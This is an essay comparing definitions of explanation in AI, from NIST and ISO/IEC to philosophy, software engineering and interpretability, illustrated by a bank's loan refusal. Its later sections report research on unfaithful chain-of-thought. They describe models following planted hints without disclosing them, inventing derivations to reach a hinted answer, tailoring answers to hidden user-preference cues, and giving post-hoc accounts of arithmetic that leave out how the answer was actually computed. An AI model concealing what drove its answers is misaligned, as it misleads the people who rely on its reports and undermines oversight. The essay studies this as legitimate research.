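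The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. A programmer could follow the page of code that baffled the applicant, so the page is an explanation under a literal reading. The definition of explainability is stricter, because the system must enable "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The bank could therefore have given an explanation without making its system explainable to the applicant.

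A person can also have an interpretation without being given an explanation. ISO/IEC defines an interpretation as the result of a person understanding a rationale or justification, and notes that people can reach that understanding by observation, without anyone expressing the rationale or justification to them. If an engineer opens the file containing the loan formula and understands why the model refuses people, she has an interpretation. ISO/IEC counts this as explainability, while Phillips and colleagues would say that the model already contained an explanation.

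This use of "interpretation" almost reverses Broniatowski's. For him, the mechanic who knows that irregular fuel flow turned on the light has an explanation, and the driver who knows to visit a garage has an interpretation. Under TS 6254, the mechanic has the interpretation, because she understands the cause. The driver may have none, since he can know what to do about the light without understanding why it came on.

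The three sets of definitions give different verdicts on letters that the bank might send to the refused applicant:

| What the bank sends | Four principles | NISTIR 8367 | TS 6254 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic behind her score | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation, giving a rationale |
| A record of the training data | Explanation of the process | Neither term clearly fits | Transparency |
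| "Most earlier borrowers with similar figures fell behind" | Explanation, as support | Closer to an interpretation | Explanation, if the looser reading of justification is right |
| "Our model calculated that we should refuse you" | Explanation, but an empty one | Hardly an explanation, since it describes no mechanism | Probably not an explanation, since it identifies no specific cause |
| A letter wrongly blaming unstable employment | Explanation that fails the accuracy test | Not an explanation, on the abstract's wording | Not a rationale, but possibly a justification |

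The ISO/IEC definition is stricter than the four principles about training records and empty sentences, so a vendor would find it harder to claim that its product explains every decision. It is more lenient about reasons the system never used, because ISO/IEC has no equivalent of the Explanation Accuracy principle among its definitions. A contract that adopted the TS 6254 definition could make up for this by accepting only rationales, at least for decisions that people may want to contest.

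## Definitions from philosophy, psychology and software engineering

The official definitions differ on whether an explanation has to be true and whether anyone has to understand it. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about whether an explanation must be true and whether it must name causes. Psychologists have studied which explanations people look for and accept, and software engineers have drawn on both fields to write definitions that a system could be tested against.

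### Deduction from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument. Its premises include at least one general law and usually some particular facts, and its conclusion states the thing to be explained. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow from them logically but not follow if the law is removed.

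The loan refusal fits this pattern:

- General rule: the model scores every applicant by the formula and refuses anyone who scores below zero.
- Particular facts: she earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history.
- Conclusion: the model refuses her.

The rule applies to every applicant, though it is not a law of nature, since the bank could change it. A letter that gave unstable employment as the reason would not be an explanation on this account, because one of its premises would be false.

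The best-known objection involves a flagpole. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but this doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Likewise, anyone who knows the applicant's score, her missed payment and her two years of history can use the formula to deduce that she earns exactly $40,000, but her score doesn't explain her salary.

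A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. The model refuses everyone who scores below zero, so it also refuses everyone who scores below zero and applies on a Tuesday. If the applicant scored below zero and applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from the second rule, although the day made no difference.

Hempel doubted that the idea of one thing "bringing about" another was clear enough to use in a definition of explanation, but most of his critics concluded that the definition needed it.

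### Causes and interventions

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". Miller (2017) opens the philosophy chapter of *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* with this definition. Under it, a flagpole's height can explain its shadow, but the shadow can't explain the height, because the height is part of the shadow's causal history and not the reverse.

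Lewis's definition is broad. The causal history of the bank's refusal includes the applicant's missed payment, the meeting at which the bank chose its cut-off and the electricity that kept its computers running. Miller points out that the causes of a physical event can go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops. Lewis held that people want different parts of a causal history at different times. Under his definition, a remark about the electricity would still be an explanation of the refusal, though a poor one. Phillips and colleagues similarly separate whether something is an explanation from how good it is, but they do not limit explanations to causes.

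James Woodward set a higher standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where he held that an explanation must show how the result would have differed if its causes had been different. The test is an intervention, which changes one factor without disturbing anything else that could affect the result. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground leaves the pole the same. Changing the applicant's recorded income to $48,000 raises her score to zero, but overwriting her score with a zero would not change her income. By the same test, income does not explain the postcode bank's refusals, because raising a southern applicant's income would not change the bank's decision.

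Miller summarises theories of this kind too strictly. In his wording, one event causes another only if any change to the second can come about "solely by intervening on" the first. By that test, her income would not be a cause of the refusal, because removing the missed payment would also have reversed the decision. Woodward requires only that some intervention on the cause would change the effect.

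Critics object that Woodward's account is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. He replied that he was not trying to define causation in non-causal terms. A tester can find out whether income affects the decision without already knowing the answer, but needs some other causal knowledge, such as that editing the income field does not also edit the postcode. This requirement is rarely a problem with software, where a tester can change one field at a time.

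Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Editing the missed-payments field helps answer the first question by showing how the model responds to that field. It does not show that missing a payment makes a borrower more likely to default, because the model may be using missed payments as a sign of something else, such as unstable income.

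### Answers to why-questions

Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, a set of alternatives the questioner contrasts with it, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. The context usually supplies the alternatives and the standard without anyone stating them.

The contrast can change the correct answer. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, one answer is that she earned $8,000 too little. If she asks why it refused her rather than passing her file to a loan officer, the shortfall was about $4,000. Officers see applications with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Hers was 0.40, and an income of $44,000 would have raised it to just over 0.45. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved her brother, who has the same income and credit history,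 the answer is her missed payment.

Van Fraassen thought that context could even make a shadow explain the height of a tower. In his story, a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset. Critics reply that the man's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more damaging objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They argued that if context can supply any standard of relevance, any true statement can explain any other. Among astrologers, the positions of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth would count as relevant to the date of his death, so they would explain why he died on that day. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that a scientific explanation must use standards that science accepts, but then his theory relies mainly on those standards to rule answers out.

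Regulation B does not let a US lender explain a credit decision by citing a factor that its model did not use. Few other uses of AI have a rule this specific.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller also treats explanations as answers to why-questions, but he bases this on research into human behaviour. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four main conclusions for designers of explainable AI:

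- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they do not mention the alternative.
- They expect one or two causes, which the explainer selects from a much longer list.
- Citing a probability satisfies them less than citing a cause.
- Explaining is a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. When a person asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, it replies that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. In Miller's table, spiders and beetles also differ in their wings, their number of eyes and whether those eyes are compound, but the difference in legs is enough to answer the question.

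Explaining can be harder when the alternative is unstated, because the program has to guess it. But *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, notes that an explainer who knows the alternative needs to understand only the difference between the two cases. A bank with a very complex model could tell the applicant how she differed from her brother without listing every cause of her refusal.

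On this view, the earlier table of contributions is only the raw material for an explanation. Miller calls finding the causes "causal attribution", one part of a process that also includes selecting causes and conveying them. A letter giving only her approval probability of 0.40 would explain even less, because it names no cause.

One can object that Miller describes how people explain things, whereas a standard should specify how they ought to. People's choices of causes are biased, as Miller acknowledges, and the experiments with placebic explanations showed that a sentence with no information can sometimes satisfy them. A bank could learn which reasons customers like best and give them those. Miller does not recommend this, and says that truth remains important. He argues that designers who rely on their own intuitions will produce explanations that suit other designers. His survey is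 also mostly limited to everyday explanations of particular events, so it is a better guide to writing the applicant's letter than a report for an auditor, who may need the complete list of causes.

### Definitions for software engineers

In software engineering, a "non-functional requirement" is a quality that a system must have, such as security or ease of use, rather than a task it must perform. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed treating explainability this way, and hoped that doing so would eventually lead to a standard process for certifying systems. Certification needs a definition with conditions that an assessor can check.

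*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines an explanation as a representation of information that makes any representative member of a target group understand the matter in question. Its example is a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The message log would explain the route only to an engineer, while a symbol on the map would explain it to most drivers. Because the definition only requires representative members of the group to understand, the symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers even if one of them cannot read maps.

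The definition by Köhl and colleagues adds the aspect being explained and the context in which the explanation is given. A letter might explain one aspect of a refusal, such as which of an applicant's details counted against them, without explaining another, such as why one missed payment cancels out $16,000 of income. Context matters because a five-page letter might explain the refusal to someone reading it at home but not to someone at a busy bank counter.

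This definition makes understanding a condition, as ISO/IEC later did, so it has to distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. Bohlender and Köhl insist that believing one understands is not enough. They suggest looking at what people can do after receiving an explanation, but warn that this can mislead too. An engineer given a ready-made repair may fix a bug without understanding it.

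The definition replaces one vague word, "explanation", with another, "understanding". Bohlender and Köhl admit that "understanding" is vague, but think it is easier to study and that psychologists can help establish what it means for each group. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) reports broad agreement that explanations aim at understanding, but still little knowledge of how to define or measure it.

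The definition also doesn't allow for partial explanations. Suppose the applicant learns from a letter that her missed payment counted against her, but she still can't tell how much. If the aspect to be explained is why the bank refused her, the letter doesn't count as an explanation, because she still doesn't understand that aspect, even though she knows more than she did.

For *Exploring Explainability* (2021), Chazette, Brunotte and Speith reviewed 229 papers and held a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. They then defined a system as explainable if someone or something can give information that "enables" a particular person to understand an aspect of the system in a given context. In her 2023 doctoral thesis, Chazette loosened this condition, requiring only that an explanation contribute to the person's understanding.

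*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from this literature, proposes a unified one, and then revises it.

| Definition | What the information must do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues, 2019 | Make any representative of a group understand | Aspect and context |
| Bersani and others, 2023 | Make the matter interpretable by a group | Group only |
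| Chazette, 2023 | Contribute to a person's understanding | Context |
| Schwammberger and others, 2024 | Make the matter understandable by a group | Goal |
| Leue and colleagues, first version | Contribute to a representative's understanding | Context and goal |
| Leue and colleagues, revised version | Be provably correct and contribute measurably to a representative's understanding | Context and goal |

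The goal is what the explainer wants to achieve, such as trust in the system. Leue and colleagues prefer "contribute" because explaining is usually an exchange, and one piece of information is rarely enough. The applicant might read the bank's letter, phone to ask about the missed payment, and understand the refusal only after the call. The letter and the call are both explanations under Chazette's wording.

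They also allow one system to explain another later. In their example, a man tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was being cleaned.

The revised version is much more demanding. The bank could meet "provably correct" for the loan model by publishing the formula and repeating the arithmetic, but it would struggle to do so for a large neural network. "Measurably" means someone would have to test the letter on representative applicants. Leue and colleagues say their case study confirms the need for these conditions, but the study consists of two invented traffic scenarios that they analysed without testing anyone.

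They also write in their conclusion that the added conditions are "not necessary for explanations", and that explanations based on false information are undesirable. This suggests that a false explanation is still an explanation, which their revised definition denies. It would be more consistent to read the first definition as defining an explanation and the revised one as defining a good explanation. The two definitions would then work much like NIST's, with correctness tested after something has qualified as an explanation.

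Engineers disagree about readable models as well. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a simple linear model interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can see how it gets from input to output. But they say it is not explainable on its own, since showing its weights to a layperson "will likely mean nothing to them". It becomes explainable when another program turns the relevant weights into an intelligible message. The loan formula would therefore need something like the arithmetic letter to be explainable.

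### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin takes almost the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that readable models supply their own explanations, and that the accounts people attach to opaque models should not be called explanations.

She argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. Any useful explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and people cannot tell whether it is wrong in their own case.

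Rudin also objects that a surrogate can use different inputs from the model, even when their outputs closely agree. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The postcode bank's surrogate had the same flaw. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

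An explanation can be accurate but too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a husky, one marking the evidence for the label "husky" and the other marking the evidence for "flute". The heatmaps look almost identical, so in van Fraassen's terms, neither answers the contrastive question of why the classifier would choose one label rather than the other.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "You would have got the loan with an income of $48,000", can be exactly true without copying the model, whether the model is readable or opaque. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the bank cannot tell which change would be easiest for the applicant. She adds that the answer may change as the applicant tries, for instance if a pay rise proves harder to get than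 expected.

Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be tiny. A lender could use hundreds of rules, each enough for a refusal, and show a refused applicant only the one that applied to her, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The reason would be short and true, however long the full list was. But if two rules applied to her, fixing only one problem would not get her the loan, so the lender would need to tell her about both.

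Her alternative requires a good readable model. For COMPAS, she points to three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did on data from one Florida county. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. It is also much harder to define for language models, so the question of what makes an explanation faithful remains for those systems.

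### Explaining a network's internal steps

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by studying the computation inside it. Researchers look for internal features, which represent things such as a word's meaning, and for the circuits that connect them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces the approach to twentieth-century work on mechanisms in science and philosophy. In that tradition, one explains a heartbeat by describing the parts of the heart and what each does. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) defines mechanisms as organised entities and activities that produce regular changes, and treats scientific laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope. Hempel and Oppenheim worked in the opposite order, starting from laws.

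Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks with four properties. In plain terms, the explanations are:

- Model-level: they concern the network itself.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist inside it.
- Causal-mechanistic: they give the steps by which causes produce the result.
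- Falsifiable: an experiment could show them to be wrong.

The definition assumes that a trained network's internal computations are already an explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches those computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the two layer by layer. If the explanation implies the value sᵢ at layer i, and the network's actual value there is xᵢ, the two should be close at every layer for the data in question.

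They call this explanatory faithfulness, and contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. Suppose an analyst replaced the loan formula with a table listing the decision for every possible applicant. The table would have behavioural faithfulness because it would always agree with the model, but it would lack explanatory faithfulness because the model multiplies and adds while the table only looks up the answer.

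This gives Ayonrinde and Jaburi a possible reply to Rudin. They hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains and can describe a computation at a higher level than individual multiplications. An explanation such as "this part of the network adds two numbers" could match the network's steps while being much shorter than the network. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

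The reply works only if networks compute in ways that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and admit that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. They cite cases where researchers have found algorithms inside networks, but accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

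Researchers have not settled on this definition. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and still depends largely on human judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the field's explanations are often incomplete. For example, researchers may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris without knowing whether other components do the same job. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only a single token (a word or part of a word), and behaviour that develops over a long answer remains hard to explain. Researchers can therefore seldom show that an explanation of a large model meets the standard in full.

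*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) takes a broader view of interpretability. It includes the model's mechanisms, but also whether people can query the model, see its code, retrain it and read how its developers trained it. On this view, documentation helps make a model interpretable even if it describes no internal steps.

### Five items under each definition

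The table below applies the definitions to the applicant who asks the bank why it turned her down. In these examples, everything she receives is true except the story.

- The coefficients come with the formula and the cut-off.
- The feature attribution compares her with the average applicant.
- The counterfactual tells her that $48,000 would have been enough.
- The model card gives the model's purpose, training data and accuracy.
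- The story blames unstable employment, and she believes it.

Some verdicts are extrapolations. The philosophers were not writing about software, Rudin gives no formal definition, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote about neural networks.

| Definition | Coefficients | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Model card | False story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Yes, with her figures | No, it states no law | No, it states no law | No | No |
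| Lewis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a remote one | No |
| Woodward | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Van Fraassen | Yes, with her figures | If it uses the contrast she has in mind | Yes | No | An answer, but a false one |
| Miller | Not until someone selects from them | Not until someone selects from it | Yes | No | No |
| Köhl and colleagues | Only if typical applicants can use them | Only if typical applicants understand it | Yes, for one aspect | No | No |
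| Leue and colleagues, first version | If they help at all | If it helps at all | Yes | If it helps at all | Possibly |
| Leue and colleagues, revised version | If tests show that they help | If tests show that it helps | If tests show that it helps | If tests show that it helps | No |
| Rudin | Yes | Often only a summary, if the model is opaque | Not sufficient for high stakes | No | No |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Yes | Only if it matches the model's steps | No | No | No |
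| NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the process | Yes, but an inaccurate one |

Woodward's "partly" reflects how many questions each item answers. The formula shows what would happen after any change to her details, while the counterfactual covers only one change. The attribution covers one change for each input, showing how much her score would rise if she had the average applicant's figure for that input.

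Only NIST's definition clearly covers all five, because Phillips and colleagues left the tests of quality to their other principles, while most of the other definitions include at least one such test. Applying those principles as well removes much of the disagreement, since they rule out the false story and any coefficients that the applicant cannot use.

The model card, by contrast, can pass all of NIST's tests as an explanation of the process. Lewis would also accept it, since the training data helped cause the refusal, but he would probably call it a poor answer to her question. Most of the others would reject it because it gives no reason why the bank refused her in particular.

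A regulator could close this gap without adopting a new definition. Following Woodward, it could require any explanation of a decision about a person to correctly state at least one change to that person's details that would have changed the result. The counterfactual does this directly, and the bank could work out such a change from the formula. Even an accurate model card could not meet the requirement.

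## A model's own account of its reasoning

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from people or from separate software. A language model can write its own in ordinary sentences and then answer questions about it. Phillips and colleagues already had a category for this in 2021. They sorted explanations by how much the recipient can interact with the system. Declarative explanations, such as refusal letters, allow the least interaction. In a one-way interaction, the person chooses the question. In a two-way interaction, the person can follow up, and the system can ask for more detail or suggest other questions. At the time, they knew of no two-way interactions.

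Suppose a bank replaces its formula for assessing loan applications with a language model. A refused applicant asks why, and the model replies that her missed payment counted most. She asks whether an income of $48,000 would have been enough, and it replies that it would. Under the formula, anyone could have confirmed that answer by arithmetic. The language model's answer is a prediction of its own behaviour, and the bank can check it only by running the model again with the higher income.

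In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose designing systems for such conversations. They say conventional explainable AI answers "How did the algorithm decide?", while the systems they want would answer "Why does this make sense?" They drew their design principles from the research literature, fieldwork with six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts. A nurse could learn why a dose change makes clinical sense without learning how the system arrived at it. Such an account, like what Broniatowski calls an interpretation, can make sense and still be untrue of the system. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping these explanations faithful is a problem for governance.

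### Output, process or both

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Developers use this property by training reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model generates this written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, from the question, and then generates the answer from both.

Under NIST's definitions, this reasoning is output because the model produces it while performing its task. It is also part of the decision process, because the model computes the answer from it, and an explanation, because it is reasoning related to the output. An agent's log can have the same three roles.

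An account the model writes after giving its answer is also output, but it comes too late to have affected the decision. If the applicant asks for reasons the next day, the model works from her file and its earlier reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so such accounts are unlikely to come from introspection. It adds that asking a model to explain itself while it decides may change the decision.

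Even reasoning written before the answer records only part of the process, because the network does a great deal of computation to produce each token. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that placing meaningless filler text before the answer raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contained no reasoning steps, so the model must have done useful computation that the text did not record.

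Users may not see the reasoning at all. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts designed to draw it out. None of the other models did this. The researchers had defined this kind of refusal by reading GPT-5's responses, which partly explains the high rate. A system like this could still satisfy the Explanation principle if its developer can access the reasoning, since the principle does not require showing it to users.

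### Planting a hint

To find out whether written reasoning mentions what influenced an answer, researchers can introduce an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
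3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The bank could do the same. Suppose its language model approves an applicant, but refuses her once someone adds a note saying the branch manager would turn her down. If the model's stated reasoning for the refusal cites only her missed payment, which was in the file both times, it leaves out the note that changed the decision.

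Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on the next question, even when it led to a wrong answer, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. A forum post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the result counts against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but disputes the broader conclusions that people draw from it.

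Those models predate reasoning models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic to reach 4 in its derivation. Young adds that when further training made models exploit such hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

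### What newer models disclose

Young tested twelve reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs that included a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the developer may have updated the model in between, so the higher score does not show that the model had become more open about using hints.

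The method of judging also made a large difference. For the main results, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, then passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
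| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data on the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every text influenced by the professor mentioned the professor, but the main judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A text can mention the opinion, appear to set it aside, and then give other reasons for the same answer. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on whether the reader needs to know that the opinion was present or that it decided the answer.

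Someone who reads only the final answer learns less than someone who also reads the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that, in cases where the hint influenced the model, the hint's keywords appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both the reasoning and the answer 32.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers. Some of the keywords, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can occur for other reasons, so the figures for the reasoning may be too high. Still, if the bank sent the applicant only the model's answer, her letter could omit the manager's note, while an auditor with access to the reasoning would find it.

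More recent models also leave gaps in their stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt gave a cue about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then raised a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a tool.

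Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning included a statement that the model was tailoring its answer to the preference. This is stricter than checking for any mention of the cue. If a model follows the preference in half its answers and the reasoning includes such a statement in 40% of those, the other 60%, or 30% of all its answers, follow the preference without disclosure.

All fifteen models said less often that they were tailoring their answers to the user's preference when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary, and less often when it came through a tool than from the user. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, leaving nothing to disclose,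 but coincidence would not explain why the same cue produced fewer disclosures when it came through a tool.

This matters for the bank's loan agent, which gets its records through tools. If the manager's opinion arrived in an email the agent retrieved, the agent would probably be less likely to state in its reasoning that it had acted on that opinion. Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the leading proprietary models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

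### Testing a stated reason

The hint experiments look for causes the text omits. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested the reasons a model did give. The model answered a question by choosing one of several candidates, each described in a short profile. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and a fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked the question again.

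In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model chose that film. When he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, it kept its original choice.

Across three small models choosing among four candidates, the missing fact had some effect. When only one of the two added sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six candidates. In the test with six, an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to a profile the model had not mentioned. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any text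 to the rejected candidate's profile.

In a pilot, about 32% of the model's specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. The bank could catch this kind of error by reading the file, without testing the model. For example, it could find a payslip in the file of an applicant whom the model had refused for lack of proof of income.

### How a model added 36 and 59

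Researchers can also trace the computation inside a network and compare it with the model's account. In 2025, Lindsey and others did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map the internal steps that contribute to an output. Barez and colleagues report that the model solved sums such as 36 + 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Other features calculated more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

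The answer was right, and anyone who has learned addition at school can follow the account. But it fails Explanation Accuracy because it leaves out the lookup. It would better fit ISO/IEC's definition of a justification, since column addition is sufficient to reach 95.

This result comes from one model doing simple sums. The model wrote its account after answering, so the result does not show that reasoning written before an answer is equally inaccurate. Later studies have examined reasoning written before the answer. Young reports that Boppana and others (2026) analysed models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then continue to generate reasoning. Ye and others (2026) found that reasoning had less influence on the answer once the model was 70–85% of the way through the text. A model may therefore write the later part of its reasoning after it has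 already settled on an answer.

### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call such reasoning faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and all the relevant causes are disclosed. They doubt that current models can meet this standard, because a network processes information along many routes at once while text can describe only one sequence of steps. In one experiment they cite, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12 did not change the answer. In another example, a model wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct figure of 13 without comment.

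They are partly concerned about how other researchers use these texts. Of 1,000 recent papers they examined, 244 treated written reasoning as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. They would keep written reasoning for communication but require further checks before anyone relied on it as an account of the model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one, and that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They ran hint tests on three small models and found that at least 80% of the influenced texts failed to mention the hint. When they replaced each failing text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the text had mattered to the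 answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that such texts can carry part of the hint's influence to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question up to 128 times. If a text leaves out the hint only for brevity, they reasoned, some of the other attempts should mention it. They estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would do so:

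chance = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For one model given the professor's opinion, the average chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. It stayed below 50% for the other two models. For other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

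A model can score high on this measure while rarely disclosing the hint. If it followed the hint in all 128 attempts but mentioned it in only 16, or one in eight, the formula would still give about a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts. The applicant gets only one explanation, so the relevant rate for her is one in eight. The distinction between a false explanation and an incomplete one also helps her little if the missing detail is the manager's note. The explanation may correctly state that her missed payment counted against her, but she would contest the decision differently if she knew about the note.

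Others argue that the hint tests use tasks that do not require written reasoning. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a Google DeepMind study that found written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. METR accepts that readers cannot take everything in the text at face value, but says its own experiments suggest that the text may contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring planning or memory.

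This gives the bank a reason to trust some parts of the model's written reasoning more than others. If the model had to work out a repayment schedule over 60 months, it would probably need to write down intermediate balances, which an auditor could check. But it could decide that one missed payment was too many without writing down any steps. Models may need to write down less as they improve, since the experiments with filler text show that some can already do part of the work without writing out the steps.

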